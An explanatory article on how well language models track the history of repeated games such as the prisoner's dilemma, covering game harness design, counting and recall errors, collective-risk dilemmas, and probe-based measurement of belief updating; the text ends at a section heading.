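# How well language models track the history of long repeated games and keep to a strategy

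## How a language model plays a repeated game

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game for many rounds, so each choice can depend on earlier ones. Economists and psychologists have used such games for decades to study how people cooperate, retaliate and forgive. Since 2023, researchers have also had language models play them against simple programmed opponents or other models, and have described the models as forgiving, vengeful or selfish. These descriptions assume that the model had an accurate account of the earlier rounds when it moved. Whether it did depends partly on the model and partly on the software that runs the game.

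### The game and four ways to play it

Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, without talking, either to cooperate or to defect. In the usual version they then collect these points (the row player's first):

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the "conventional values" of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The game is a dilemma only because of their order, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) writes as T > R > P > S: temptation, reward, punishment, sucker's payoff. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent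 defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting in a single round, but if both defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 3.

Repetition changes this, because a player can punish today's defection tomorrow. A strategy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability of each action, for every possible history, and four strategies come up constantly. Always cooperate and always defect ignore the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects for ever. Here is what each plays against an opponent who defects once, in round 3:

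| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | ? |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | D |

The strategies differ greatly in how far back a player must remember. Tit-for-tat depends only on the opponent's last move, as Rapoport and colleagues stress. Grim trigger depends on whether the opponent has ever defected, which may have happened many rounds earlier.

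Which strategy earns most depends on the opponent and on how the game ends. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have nothing to protect by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) ran ten-round games of this kind in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* and note that constant defection is the equilibrium. If instead each round is followed by another with probability *p*, there is no known last round, so this reasoning doesn't apply. Against grim trigger, always cooperating then earns 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3/(1 − *p*) points on average, while defecting from now on earns 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well once *p* reaches 1/2. Tit-for-tat resumes cooperating after the other player does, so a player can also defect once,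 cooperate during the punishment in the next round, and return to mutual cooperation. Over those two rounds, this earns 5 + 0 instead of 3 + 3*p*, which is more unless *p* is at least 2/3.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, told their model there was a 70% chance of another round. At that probability, cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat, but only by a small margin (5.1 points against 5 over the two rounds). Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, used 99%, which makes the margin wide.

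### One round, step by step

A language model keeps no memory between calls (a call is one request and one reply). Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, call the models "inherently stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs programmers to send the full conversation each time, and OpenAI describes each text request as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store a conversation on their servers and resend it for the programmer, but the model still receives the text as input, and OpenAI still charges for it.

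So in round 6, a model's only information about rounds 1 to 5 is in the prompt, and this includes any plans it made. A model may write in its reasoning trace (the text it produces while choosing a move) that it will play tit-for-tat from now on. Unless the program includes that text in the next round's prompt, the model can only infer the plan from its own past moves.

The program that runs the game therefore does a good deal of work. It writes out the rules, adds the history and an instruction, and sends the whole to the model. A prompt for round 6, in the position of the tit-for-tat player above, might look like this:

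```
Players A and B play the same game many times. You are player A.
In each round, both players choose Cooperate or Defect at the same time.
If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1 point.
If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets 0.
After each round, there is a 90% chance of another round.
Your aim is to collect as many points as possible overall.
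```

Round 1: A Cooperate, B Cooperate. A +3, B +3.
Round 2: A Cooperate, B Cooperate. A +3, B +3.
Round 3: A Cooperate, B Defect.    A +0, B +5.
Round 4: A Defect,    B Cooperate. A +5, B +0.
Round 5: A Cooperate, B Cooperate. A +3, B +3.
Totals so far: A 14, B 14.

It is now round 6. Think it through, then finish with one line:
MOVE: Cooperate   or   MOVE: Defect
```

The model replies, perhaps with a few paragraphs of reasoning and then a final line. A parser, code that searches the reply for the move, picks out "Cooperate". Meanwhile, the program has obtained B's move from a fixed rule or from a second model prompted from B's side. The program then looks up the payoffs, adds a line to the log, and builds the prompt for round 7 from the longer log.

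Studies differ in almost every detail of this loop. Akata and colleagues asked for a single token, F or J, with no reasoning. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, asked for a structured record with an action and a reason. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), the moves are named after colours, so the model is less likely to recognise a famous game and answer from familiarity. But Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, name the prisoner's dilemma in their standard prompt. Many programs include only a window of recent history, such as the last ten rounds, and the length of that window can change how much a model cooperates.

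### Five places where a round can go wrong

A round can fail because of an error in the model or in the program that runs the game. The program may supply an incorrect record of earlier rounds. The model may misread the record, draw the wrong conclusion about its opponent from it, or choose a poor move. The program may then extract the wrong move from the model's reply.

The record a model receives can be incomplete or misleading. Fontana and colleagues print a sample prompt for round 7 that lists only rounds 2 to 6 and states that "in total" player A collected 7 points. Those points come from the five rounds shown, so the true total is higher unless A scored nothing in round 1. A model that answers "7" has still read its prompt correctly. The prompt used by Tirapongprasert and colleagues has a similar problem. It gives a 70% chance of another round, but every game lasted thirty rounds. Games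 with a 30% chance of ending after each round would reach round 30 only about once in 31,000 times.

Reading fails when the record is correct but the model draws a false conclusion from it. In the prompt above, the model might attribute A's defection in round 4 to B, or add up the points wrongly. Fontana and colleagues tested for this with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all now old models. They replaced the instruction to choose a move with questions such as which round it was, what a player had done in round 5, and how many points a player had.

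A model can also read every move correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about what type of opponent it is playing. Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence, asked the model which of five types the opponent was, and recorded the probability of each answer. In round 10 of one game against tit-for-tat, the probability of the right answer stayed close to 1 for about seventeen sentences. The model then returned to its own defection in round 3, and within about eight more sentences the probability of tit-for-tat fell almost to zero.

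A model may not act on what it believes its opponent will do. Akata and colleagues found this with GPT-4 in another game, the Battle of the Sexes, where two players gain only by picking the same option but each prefers a different one. The opponent alternated between the two options. GPT-4 predicted this pattern correctly from round 5 onward when asked, but in ordinary play it kept choosing the option it preferred. When the experimenters made it predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate in round 6.

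Errors in extracting a model's move from its answer can seriously distort a game. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, on GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, the program retried once when it could not find a valid move, and recorded a defection if the retry also failed. Under that rule, a model that always chooses to cooperate but gives an unreadable answer in one round in ten, even after the retry, ends up with a cooperation rate (the share of rounds in which it cooperates) of 90% and a series of defections that appear unprovoked. The next prompt presents each false defection to the model as its own move, and a tit-for-tat opponent retaliates against it.

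### Missing information is not an error

Suppose a model sees a window of ten rounds in which both players defected every time. The opponent could be playing always defect, tit-for-tat (copying the model's own defections), or grim trigger that the model has already set off, and the window gives no way to tell which. If the model started with equal odds on these three strategies, always cooperate and a coin-flipper, it should now give each of the first three a probability of almost exactly one third, because always cooperate is ruled out and a coin-flipper would produce ten defections in a row only once in 1,024 tries.

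Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both open with cooperation, so an opponent who defected in all of rounds 1 to 10 cannot be playing either. Ten straight defections are ambiguous only when the window no longer includes round 1, which in a game with a ten-round window happens from round 12 onward. Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge that with a truncated history several opponent types can be "observationally equivalent", so assigning a low probability to the true type is not always a mistake.

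Probability theory can help show whether a wrong estimate comes from missing information or from the model's own error. When the opponent follows a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat, that rule predicts the true record with certainty, so correct updating on an accurate record never lowers the rule's probability below its starting value. If five types start out equally likely, the true type's probability should never fall below 20%. An estimate of one third for tit-for-tat after ten mutual defections reflects missing information. Missing information doesn't explain the collapse to nearly zero in round 10 of the game described above, because the window still held every earlier round.

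When information is missing, a model may also be unable to see why it made its earlier choices. Suppose a model playing grim trigger began defecting because its opponent defected in round 3, but it sees only rounds 4 to 13 when it chooses in round 14. If it goes back to cooperating, it may have forgiven the opponent, or it may have done so because it could no longer see the defection.

### From moves to a disposition

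If the log shows that A defected after the earlier prompt for round 6, there are several possible explanations. The model may have been playing tit-for-tat and mistaken B's cooperation in round 5 for a defection. This is a tracking error, meaning a false answer or assumption about the round number, a past move or a total that the prompt allows the model to know. Or the model may have read everything correctly but replaced tit-for-tat with a harsher rule. This change of rule is strategic inconsistency. (The defection in round 4 was not inconsistent, since tit-for-tat prescribed it.) Or the model may have been inclined all along to take advantage of a partner who had gone back to cooperating. Only this last explanation concerns a disposition, meaning a stable tendency, such as willingness to cooperate or to retaliate, that would appear if the model tracked the history correctly. The log entry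 would be the same in all three cases, and also if the parser had failed.

Researchers infer a model's dispositions from its moves partly because its own explanations are unreliable. Fontana and colleagues point out that a model's account of why it defected comes after the fact and can itself be a hallucination. Moves have fixed payoffs, are easy to collect by the thousand, and can be compared with decades of data on people. Because models learn from human writing, Fontana and colleagues also hoped that play in classic games would reveal the norms and values the models had picked up, and so help with auditing them. They turn each log into scores for traits such as niceness and forgiveness. The score for retaliation divides the number of immediate defections by the number of provocations, so a provocation that the model never registered counts as one it let pass.

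The traits inferred from a model's play may depend on the prompt. Akata and colleagues called GPT-4 unforgiving because it never cooperated again with an opponent who had defected once. This held when they changed the labels, the order of the options and the currency of the payoffs. But when they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it was cooperating again by round 3. Ye and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-5.2 a short description of the player to act as, written either as plain prose or as a bullet list with matching content. The cooperation rate was 98.2% with the prose and 23.0% with the list.

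Neither result shows that the models misread the rules or the log of past moves. Checking for that requires a different kind of test. Fontana and colleagues complained in 2024 that earlier studies had mostly skipped this test and assumed that a model could follow both.

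## Counting rounds and recalling earlier moves

The simplest way to find out whether a model has followed a game is to ask it about the game. Fontana and colleagues seem to have been the first to do this systematically. They questioned Llama 2 and Llama 3 (both 70-billion-parameter versions) and GPT-3.5 in every round of three 100-round games against an opponent that cooperated or defected at random with equal probability.

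### What the models could answer

The table lists the questions and shows where a model could find each answer in the final version of the prompt.

| Group | Question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | What is the lowest or highest payoff in one round? | List of payoffs |
| Rules | Which actions may A play? | Stated |
| Rules | What does X get if X plays *p* and Y plays *q*? | List of payoffs |
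| Time | Which round is it now? | Stated |
| Time | What did X play in round *i*? | One line of the transcript |
| Time | How many points did X collect in round *i*? | One line of the transcript |
| State | How often has X chosen *p*? | Stated |
| State | What is X's total payoff? | Stated |

In each round, the experimenters asked about both players' moves in every earlier round. They therefore asked 9,900 questions per game about single moves, but only 100 about the current round.

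Most accuracies lay between 0.8 and 1.0. These scores are less impressive when the answer is easy to guess. A past move has only two possible values, so a model that recalled 60% of the moves and guessed the rest at random would score about 0.8. Guessing helps much less with the points from one round, which can be 0, 1, 3 or 5, or with the round number, which can be anything up to 100. An accuracy of 0.8 is also rather low for actual play. A model with an independent 0.8 chance of reading each of an opponent's last ten moves correctly would get all ten right only 11% of the time.

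Llama 2's accuracy on counts and totals depended on the prompt. An early version gave the transcript without any totals, so Llama 2 had to add up the points itself, and it did much worse on the number of times a player had chosen an action and on the total payoff. Its accuracy became nearly perfect once Fontana and colleagues wrote the sums into the prompt. This change was sensible because they wanted to study how the models play, not how well they add, but it meant that a model only had to look up the answers. They tuned the prompt on Llama 2 and then gave the finished version to Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, so the high scores of those two models are no evidence that they could have worked out the totals themselves.

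Fontana and colleagues also tried adding "Let's think step by step" and a longer instruction of the same kind, but neither improved Llama 2's answers. I wouldn't expect either to help if the prompt already contains the totals.

### Why totals are harder than single moves

To report A's move in round 5, a model has to find the line for that round and copy one word from it. Transformers, the type of network behind these models, are well suited to this. Their attention mechanism compares the current position with every earlier position in the prompt, weights each one, and passes on information mainly from the best matches, so one strong match is enough wherever it appears in the transcript.

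A total has no single place in a transcript, because every line contributes to it. Attention weights add up to 1, so a part of the network that attends equally to 99 past moves computes an average and not a sum. If A cooperated in 49 of those rounds, the average is 0.495, and if A cooperated in 50, it is 0.505. The network has to tell these apart and then scale the result by the number of rounds. After five rounds, the neighbouring averages are 0.4 and 0.6, which are much easier to distinguish. (This is a simplification, since a network can combine many such parts, but it does explain why counting should get harder as the game gets longer while looking up one move need not.)

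A model that can write before it answers can also go through the transcript line by line and keep a running total. This replaces one hard count with many look-ups and small additions, all of which have to be right. At 99% accuracy per round, a sum over 20 rounds comes out right 82% of the time, and a sum over 100 rounds 37% of the time.

Two master's theses from the University of Bologna compared how well models look up a stated number and how well they add up a total in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cremonini's *The Agent's Dilemma* tested two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Ministral 8B, in games of 10 and 20 rounds against opponents that always cooperated, always defected or played tit-for-tat. The payoffs were years in prison. After each round, the model had to report how many rounds the player had completed, which the prompt stated, and the player's total sentence so far, which it had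 to work out from the list of moves and the payoff rules.

Cremonini compared a plain model with two more elaborate agents. One could call a tool that recommended a move, and the other consisted of two copies of the model that debated before answering. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over both models:

| Agent | Rounds played | Highest sentence in one round | Lowest sentence in one round | Total sentence so far |
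|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| With tool | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Debating pair | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The plain agent almost always found the number of rounds but got fewer than half of the totals right. GPT-4o-mini got the total right almost every time against always cooperate and tit-for-tat, but did extremely badly against always defect. Cremonini reports that GPT-4o-mini was never the first to defect, so with the first two opponents, both players cooperated in every round. Each round then brought the same sentence (5 years under the usual ordering of payoffs), and the total was a single multiplication. Against always defect, the averages in the thesis imply that GPT-4o-mini cooperated in about a fifth of the rounds. It received 15 years in some rounds and 10 in others, so it had to count each kind to get the total.

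So a model's accuracy on totals depends partly on how repetitive its own play is. This may also explain why the agent with the tool did better on totals than the agent without it. The tool only advised on the next move and was not a calculator. When its advice was fixed, the agent followed it faithfully, which made its games more uniform.

Nanni, in *Prompt Sensitivity to Context in LLM Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, tested only the debating pair, but framed the scenario in three ways, as an interrogation of prisoners, a strategic game and a business investment. GPT-4o-mini gave the right number of rounds in 95%, 93% and 68% of cases respectively, and the right total in 43%, 46% and 37%. Ministral 8B did worse on the number of rounds, which it got right in 46% to 61% of cases, and gave the right total in 28% to 49%.

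Many of these failures were formatting errors rather than counting errors, such as a sentence where the program expected a number. Nanni recorded these separately. They made up 18% of GPT-4o-mini's answers about totals in the prisoner story, 44% in the game and 51% in the business story. Among the remaining answers, 53%, 83% and 75% were correct, and the number of rounds was right about 95% of the time in all three stories. These figures could be somewhat too high, because the discarded answers may have been the harder cases. Nanni also noticed that the debating copies often discussed the next move instead of answering the question.

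I would treat the two theses as one modest piece of evidence. They used the same small models and near-identical software, and Cremonini's 252 games amount to one game for each combination of settings. They also very probably report some of the same games. If one averages the two models in Nanni's prisoner story, the result is 0.71 for rounds and 0.36 for totals, against 0.71 and 0.35 for Cremonini's debating pair, and the other questions match about as closely. (For Ministral, this uses the figures in Nanni's text, since the appendix swaps the prisoner and game stories.)

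### Totals in models of 2026

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on newer models from a different game, a collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, everyone loses everything with probability *p*. An equal share of the target is 2 units per player per round. The prompt lists every past payment but not the size of the pool, so by round 10 a player has to add up 54 numbers to work it out.

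In some games, the model sat with five scripted partners who all paid 4 units in every round, or all paid nothing. At some point, the outcome is settled, because the pool has reached 120 or can no longer do so, and from then on paying is a pure waste. A model that has lost track of the pool will not know when to stop. On average, the models wasted this many units per game after the outcome was settled:

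| Model | Partners always pay 0 | Partners always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped paying almost exactly on time, which would be hard to do with a badly wrong total. GPT-5.6 Luna also wasted nothing, but it paid little from the start when its partners were generous, so its result in those games is weaker evidence of counting. The sums were also easy, because five partners who each pay 4 units contribute 20 per round and reach 120 by themselves after round 6.

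The non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept paying. Huynh and colleagues accept that arithmetic errors may explain some of this, but I doubt they are the main reason Grok 4.20 did so. When the prompt set the risk at zero, copies of Grok 4.20 still paid an average of 37.4 of their 40 units, even though the size of the pool made no difference to anyone.

Huynh and colleagues also cite another 2026 study, in which models played a simulated race to develop AI. Its researchers checked whether the models could recall the rules, track the state of the game and calculate payoffs before interpreting how they played. The study found that models could recall facts correctly and still be weak at calculating expected payoffs.

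### How small misreadings add up

Even a model that reads almost perfectly can run into trouble in a long game, because it reads so many moves. Suppose a grim-trigger player faces an opponent who always cooperates. Each time the player reads a move, it takes the move for its opposite with probability ε = 0.1%, independently of all other readings. (ε is the misreading rate.)

In round *n* there are *n* − 1 past moves. A player that rereads the whole history every round has read 1 + 2 + … + 99 = 4,950 moves by the time it chooses in round 100. If it reads each move correctly with probability 0.999, its chance of getting that far without a misreading is 0.999⁴⁹⁵⁰, or 0.7%. A player that reads only the newest move, and remembers whether it has already switched to defection, reads 99 moves, so its chance is 0.999⁹⁹, or 90.6%.

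Somewhat surprisingly, both players defect equally often on average. The rereader defects in round *n* if it misreads any of the *n* − 1 moves in front of it. The other player defects in round *n* if it has misread any of the *n* − 1 moves so far. Both probabilities are 1 − 0.999ⁿ⁻¹, which adds up to about 4.8 defections over 100 rounds. The difference is in how those defections are spread:

| | Rereads the whole history | Reads only the newest move |
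|---|---|---|
| Moves read by round 100 | 4,950 | 99 |
| Games without a misreading | 0.7% | 90.6% |
| Average number of defections | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| How they appear in the log | Scattered, in almost every game | One unbroken run, in 9.4% of games, lasting about 51 rounds on average |

Both players follow grim trigger with the same misreading rate, but an observer would probably call the rereader a cooperator who defects by mistake now and then. The other looks like a perfect cooperator in most games and a ruthless player in the rest.

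A model that receives the full transcript in every prompt can reread earlier moves. For it to rely on a summary instead, the program running the game would have to include a brief note in the prompt on whether the opponent has ever defected.

The assumption that misreadings are independent matters a lot here. If a model misreads a given line the same way every time, rereading adds no chances of error. The rereader then also has a 90.6% chance of a clean game, and if it misreads a move, it defects from then on. I don't know of any measurement of how often real models repeat their misreadings, and we can't tell from the comprehension scores above because they are averages.

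### Which round is it?

Whether a model has to count to find the round number depends on the prompt. Fontana and colleagues stated the current round and told the model that the game had 100 rounds. If a prompt only numbers the lines of the transcript, the model has to find the last number and add one, and if the lines aren't numbered, it has to count them.

A small error about the round number does little harm for most of a game but matters more near a known end. In a ten-round game against tit-for-tat with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when tit-for-tat can no longer respond. This earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. A model whose count is one round ahead defects in round 9. Tit-for-tat then defects in round 10, so the model ends up with 30 points if it defects again or 29 if it returns to cooperation. A model whose count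 is one round behind cooperates in all ten rounds and also earns 30.

Miscounting the rounds loses a model only two or three points, but it can make two models with the same plan look very different in the logs. The one that defects early appears to attack a loyal partner, and the one that misses its chance to defect appears loyal.

Players who can't count the rounds may even do better than players who can. The mathematician Abraham Neyman proved a result of this kind in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985). He modelled each player as a machine with a limited number of states. The current state determines the player's move, and the opponent's reply determines the next state. Grim trigger needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

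Suppose two grim-trigger machines play a game of *N* rounds. The only profitable deviation is to cooperate for *N* − 1 rounds and defect in the last, which takes a machine with *N* states. While both players cooperate, the machine receives the same input every round, so if it returned to an earlier state it would repeat the same cooperative moves forever. A machine with fewer than *N* states can therefore defect only in an earlier round. With the usual payoffs, that gains 2 points once and loses at least 2 points in the rounds that follow. If both machines have fewer than *N* states, neither player can gain by deviating, so mutual cooperation to the end is an equilibrium even though the game has a known last round.

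When the prompt includes "round 10 of 10", the model doesn't have to count rounds, so losing count can't keep it from defecting in the last one. If it still cooperates in that round, there must be another reason.

### What models do when they know it is the last round

Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, looked for such reasons in GPT-4's written explanations. Two copies of the model played five rounds. In each round, both received $200 if they cooperated and $100 if they defected. If only one defected, it received $300 and the other received nothing. Guo prompted each copy to pretend to be a human who either cared about fairness or had a selfish streak. The prompt also included the current round and the number of rounds left, so GPT-4 did not have to count. In each reply, GPT-4 gave its reasoning before its decision.

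GPT-4 cooperated 207 times in the last round. Almost all of these cases came from pairs in which both copies had the fairness instruction, since such pairs cooperated in 99.4% of all their choices. Guo had GPT-4 sort the reasoning texts, checked a random sample by hand, and found at least one of these misconceptions in about 80% of them:

- My defection may lead the other player to defect in this round. (The players choose at the same moment, so it can't.)
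- Mutual defection is a risk that speaks for cooperating. (If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 100.)
- The other player may retaliate. (The game is over.)

Guo does not say how common each misconception was, so it is unclear how often GPT-4 cited a risk of retaliation after the end of the game. The 80% is not a rate of miscounting. In one text that Guo prints, GPT-4 correctly states that this is the final round and that there is no risk of retaliation, but wrongly decides to cooperate because the other player might anticipate a betrayal.

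I'm also unsure how much of the cooperation these misconceptions caused. The prompt asked GPT-4 to care about fairness, and a player who cares about fairness has good reason to cooperate with a partner who has cooperated four times. GPT-4 might have cooperated even without the misconceptions. One could test this by correcting them in the prompt and seeing whether GPT-4 still cooperates, but Guo did not do this.

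In the collective-risk dilemma, Qwen3-235B made roughly the opposite mistake. When six copies played together, they typically paid 2 units each per round, but almost all paid nothing in round 10. The groups reached the target in only 2% of games, although every group would have succeeded if each player had repeated its previous payment.

A player who has paid 2 units in each of nine rounds has 22 left, and if everyone has done so the pool stands at 108. If the other five pay their 2 units again and the player does too, it keeps 20 units for certain. If it doesn't pay, the pool stops at 118 and the player keeps 22 units with probability 1 − *p*, so paying is better whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. But if the player expects somebody else to skip, its payment would be wasted and it should skip too. So when copies of Qwen3-235B play each other, skipping could be the correct choice given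 what the others will do.

The other conditions make that explanation less plausible. When its five scripted partners had paid 2 units in every round, Qwen3-235B still paid nothing in round 10, and the group missed the target by that one payment in almost every game. Huynh and colleagues also found that the model skipped paying just as often when its payment was needed as when the others' usual payments were enough. They conclude that the skipping depends on the round number, not on the amount in the pool.

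The other models took more account of the pool. In games between different models where the pool was one round of equal payments short of the target, Qwen3-235B paid nothing in 92% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 0.1%. When GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing in the last round, its payment was mostly unnecessary. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped paying once the pool had reached the target. Grok 4.20's groups had usually passed the target well before round 10.

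One such player can make a group fail. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Across all pairings, 323 groups that included Qwen3-235B failed. Huynh and colleagues calculate that 92% of them would have succeeded if Qwen3-235B had paid 2 units wherever it paid nothing in the last round, with all other payments unchanged.

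Qwen3-235B evidently identified the last round, since it changed its behaviour exactly then, but it either did not work out the pool or did not use it. This would not matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who only wants points should defect in the last round whatever has happened before. The model may have applied this familiar rule to a game where it doesn't hold, but Huynh and colleagues recorded only its choices, not its reasoning, so there is no direct evidence for that.

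The habit also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen3-235B's average payment rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units and its groups reached the target. Other rewordings hardly changed its average payment, but it dropped out in round 10 much more often under some than others.

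## Turning past moves into a belief about the opponent

A model can copy every past move correctly from its prompt and still misjudge its opponent. To choose well, it also needs to predict what the opponent will do next. This requires a belief, which is a probability for each strategy the opponent might be following, revised after every round.

Two 2026 studies looked for such beliefs in open-weight models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu examined Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, mostly against opponents that ignore the model's moves. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a smaller reasoning model and included opponents that react to its moves.

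### What a correct update looks like

Suppose the opponent is one of two types. Type 1 plays A with probability 0.8 and type 2 with probability 0.4, regardless of earlier moves. By Bayes' theorem, each A multiplies the odds in favour of type 1 by 0.8/0.4 = 2, and each B multiplies them by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so an A should raise the log odds by ln 2 (about 0.69) and a B should lower them by ln 3 (about 1.10).

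Now take a player who reacts in the right direction but only half as strongly. An A raises this player's log odds by 0.35. Starting from even odds, the two players arrive at these probabilities for type 1:

| Opponent's record | Correct updates | Updates half the correct size |
|---|---|---|
| One A | 67% | 59% |
| Eight As and two Bs | 97% | 84% |

The slower player still favours the right type after ten rounds, but is much less sure than the record warrants.

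Only the number of As and Bs matters here, not their order. Recognising tit-for-tat takes more work, because a player has to compare each of the opponent's moves with its own move from the round before.

### Reading a belief from inside the model

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token in the prompt. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and converts the sums into probabilities. Experimenters find the weights by training the probe on games in which they know the right answer, and then test it on new games. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

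Sobotka and colleagues generated 4,000 two-action games of up to 30 rounds with random payoffs, and used 65% of them for training. Random policies produced both players' past moves, so the model had not played the history it was given. The probe read the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its next move. For comparison, they also asked the model directly about its opponent.

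The probe was more accurate than the model's own answer in four of five tests, which covered these games, a simplified poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. Some of the gap may come from the probe's training, because it had learned from thousands of labelled examples while the model had to answer without any practice.

The probe might also have worked out the answer itself from moves that the model had merely stored. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple classifier on the raw record of the game. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which takes little more than counting. But when the prompt described two types of opponent and the task was to identify which one was playing, the classifier did no better than chance, while the probe did much better. So the model must already have combined the record with the descriptions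 in some way.

Accuracy fell when identifying the opponent took more steps. With one strategy per type, the probe identified the opponent in more than 75% of games for the larger models. When each type had one strategy for "red" rounds and another for "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. It was sometimes near chance when the types differed only in their payoffs, so that the model first had to work out how each type would play. These figures somewhat understate the models' ability, because two types can have similar strategies that nobody could reliably tell apart from a short record.

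### The first and latest moves stand out

Sobotka and colleagues also trained probes to recover individual past moves from Llama 3.1 70B in round 15. They counted how many passes through the training data a probe needed to reach 80% accuracy. The opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to decode, with nearly perfect accuracy after about 20 passes. Moves from the middle of the game took the longest. People's memory for lists shows a similar pattern, which psychologists call the primacy and recency effects.

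Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, defecting in the middle and cooperating again towards the end. They did not test that attack, and the probe results alone don't show that it would work. A move that takes longer to decode is still available to the model, because the transcript is in the prompt and later layers can access any line of it. The number of training passes measures how prominently the model represents a move at one point in its computation, which may have little to do with how much that move affects its belief about the opponent.

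A more direct test would be to move a single defection from round 1 to round 8 and see whether the model's belief changes. It shouldn't change if the opponent is one of the two types above, because the order of moves carries no information about which type it is.

### Updates get weaker as the game goes on

To measure how well a model revises its belief, Sobotka and colleagues used the Bayesian coherence coefficient, which Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues introduced in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). It compares the change in the model's log odds with the change that Bayes' theorem prescribes. Let *b*ₜ(1) and *b*ₜ(2) be the probabilities of the two types after round *t*, let *a*ₜ be the opponent's move in that round, and let *π*₁ and *π*₂ give the probability of each move under the two strategies. Then

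observed update = ln[*b*ₜ(1)/*b*ₜ(2)] − ln[*b*ₜ₋₁(1)/*b*ₜ₋₁(2)]

expected update = ln[*π*₁(*a*ₜ)/*π*₂(*a*ₜ)]

The coefficient for round *t* is the Pearson correlation between observed and expected updates across many games. It is 1 if the observed updates are always proportional to the correct ones, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

Proportional updates can still be too small. A model that always moves half as far as it should has a perfect coefficient of 1, so Sobotka and colleagues also fitted a line to the updates and reported its slope, which would be 0.5 for this model. When the opponent in the example plays A, such a model's log odds rise by half of ln 2.

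In the repeated games, the coefficient for the decoded beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10. Llama 3.1 70B began with a slope of about 1, so its early updates were roughly the right size, but the slope later fell well below 1. The model still mostly updated in the right direction, but it reacted less. The beliefs the models stated in words began with lower coefficients, which also declined.

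One possible cause is the averaging described in the previous section. If the model keeps something like the share of As so far, a new move can change that share by half in round 2 but by at most a tenth in round 10. By contrast, each A adds ln 2 to the correct log odds, however many moves came before. To turn the share into log odds, the model would have to scale it up by the number of rounds. A linear probe with fixed weights can't easily do that scaling, so the probe may account for part of the decline, but not all of it, since the stated beliefs declined as well.

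Some of the decline may also be harmless. Going from 99% to 99.5% certainty takes a log-odds shift of about ln 2, the same as going from 50% to 67%. By this measure, a model that stays at 99% after another A has failed to update, but the difference would change hardly any decisions. Weak updates do more harm if the model is still unsure in round 10, or if the opponent changes its strategy halfway through. The opponents in this experiment never changed theirs.

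### Losing the right answer while reasoning

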